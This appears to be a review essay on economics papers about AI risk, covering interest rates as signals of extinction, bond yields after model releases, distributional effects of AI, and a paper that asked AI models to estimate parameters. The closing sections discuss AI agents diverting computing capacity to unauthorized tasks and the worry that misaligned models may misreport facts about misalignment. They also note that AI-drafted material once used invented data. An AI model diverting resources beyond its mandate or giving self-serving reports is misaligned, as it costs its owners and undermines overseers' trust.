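Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future out of impatience, h is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the growth of consumption per person. People have less reason to save if they expect to become much richer or to die before they can spend their savings, so borrowers have to offer a higher interest rate to attract money.

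Suppose ρ is 1 percent, γ is 1 and consumption grows by 2 percent a year, so the interest rate is 3 percent. The rate would rise to 11 percent if everyone came to expect growth of 10 percent, or if they still expected 2 percent growth but saw an 8 percent yearly chance of extinction. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use this reasoning to argue that low long-term interest rates are evidence that investors expect neither outcome soon. High rates would not show which outcome investors expected.

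The test can't reliably detect risks as small as those in most forecasts. The 2026 forecasts for rapid progress imply a hazard of about 0.2 percent a year, which would raise interest rates by only about 0.2 percentage points even if the catastrophe killed everyone. Long-term rates often move that much for unrelated reasons, such as changes in government borrowing. The AI boom can also raise them, because companies borrow to build data centers.

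An investor also has little chance to profit from correctly predicting extinction, because no asset pays out afterward. She can borrow now and spend the money, but a bet on rising interest rates pays off only if other investors come to agree with her before it happens. Market prices may therefore reflect a belief in extinction less fully than a belief in faster growth.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks, whereas rising expectations of either rapid growth or extinction would have raised them. In a model with one representative consumer, the fall means that investors expected slower consumption growth or thought the extreme outcomes less likely. It is odd that a more capable AI model would make people expect less growth, so the representative consumer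 may not accurately reflect what investors fear.

### When one consumer stands for everyone

In *Hedging the Singularity*, a sudden improvement in AI raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical household's share. In one of the paper's examples, households start with 70 percent of total consumption and the owners of private AI companies have the rest.

| | Before | After | Change |
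|---|---|---|---|
| Typical households | 70 | 52.5 | −25% |
| AI owners | 30 | 97.5 | +225% |
| Total | 100 | 150 | +50% |

A model with one representative consumer would include only the last row. With the paper's γ of 4, that consumer would value an immediate 10 percent chance of this change as much as a certain 2.5 percent rise in consumption, but for the typical household the same chance is as bad as a certain 4.2 percent fall.

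Modelling a single representative consumer also gives the wrong interest rate. If the change has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, that consumer expects to be richer and saves less, which raises the safe interest rate by about 1 percentage point with the paper's values. Households expect to be poorer and save more, which lowers the rate by more than 2 points. If bond buyers fear being displaced by AI, yields could fall after a model release even though everyone expects faster economic growth. That would fit the bond movements, though they don't show that this is the cause.

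In the model, households can't buy shares in the private companies that gain most, so they buy publicly traded AI stocks as partial protection. These stocks pay more when households are poorer, so households bid up their price. With a 1 percent yearly chance of the change and no extinction risk, AI stocks trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other stocks at 13.3 times. If a fifth of such changes led to extinction, the figures would fall to 20.5 and 12.0, because stocks offer no protection against extinction. A high price for AI stocks could therefore reflect fear of losing out as well as hope of profit. One can't infer the probability of the change from the price without knowing γ and how the gains would be shared.

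The model's claim that households might block a beneficial technology also depends on γ. Its numerical example sets γ to 10, and the household prefers to stop AI even though it is more than twice as likely to gain from it as to lose. By the same calculation, a household with the baseline γ of 4 would let AI proceed.

Redistribution could make the representative-consumer assumption more accurate. Under the paper's main assumptions about waste, taxing the AI owners' consumption at about 20 percent after the change and giving the revenue to households would leave those households no worse off than before. Models with one consumer in effect assume that something like this happens. The assumption matters less for extinction, since everyone loses everything, but it matters a great deal for the gains that are supposed to justify the risk.

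AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of this paper. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, gave them a page and a half of outline and 25 tests, and they repeatedly drafted and revised the text, mathematics and code. Chen chose the best of five drafts, corrected some errors by hand and wrote the preface. There he admits that the paper's proof about blocking AI holds only without extinction risk. He attributes this flaw to his own instructions, and the testing agents missed it. In earlier drafts, the opening graph used invented data. The consumption figures above follow from simple arithmetic, so readers can check them without trusting the agents, but the model's inputs are illustrative and not estimates of what AI will do.

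### Asking AI models for the numbers

For *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter asked leading AI models to suggest plausible scenarios and ranges for the unknown numbers in his one-sector economy. The unknown numbers include how strongly AI agents value their unauthorized task and how much their diversion of computing capacity raises the risk of a shared loss. With the AI models' central answers, the economy has a single outcome, in which agents divert little and the shared risk hardly adds to the diversion. The adverse scenarios the AI models suggested lead to much larger losses.

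*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* presents its exercise as exploratory, with explicit assumptions. Pinter says measuring AI agents' preferences or the risk of misalignment would need careful statistical work, and the abstract qualifies its reassuring result with "for now".

The models' answers are cheap and quick to collect, and asking for ranges is better than choosing one convenient value. But the models learned from much of the same writing that human experts read, and from one another's output, so agreement among several of them is not independent confirmation. They are also describing the behavior of systems like themselves, so if they were misaligned in the way the paper studies, there would be particular reason to doubt their answers about misalignment. Records of how often deployed AI agents divert computing capacity, and how much this costs their owners, would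 be better evidence for the small losses. Those records could not show how likely the shared catastrophe is, because it has not happened.
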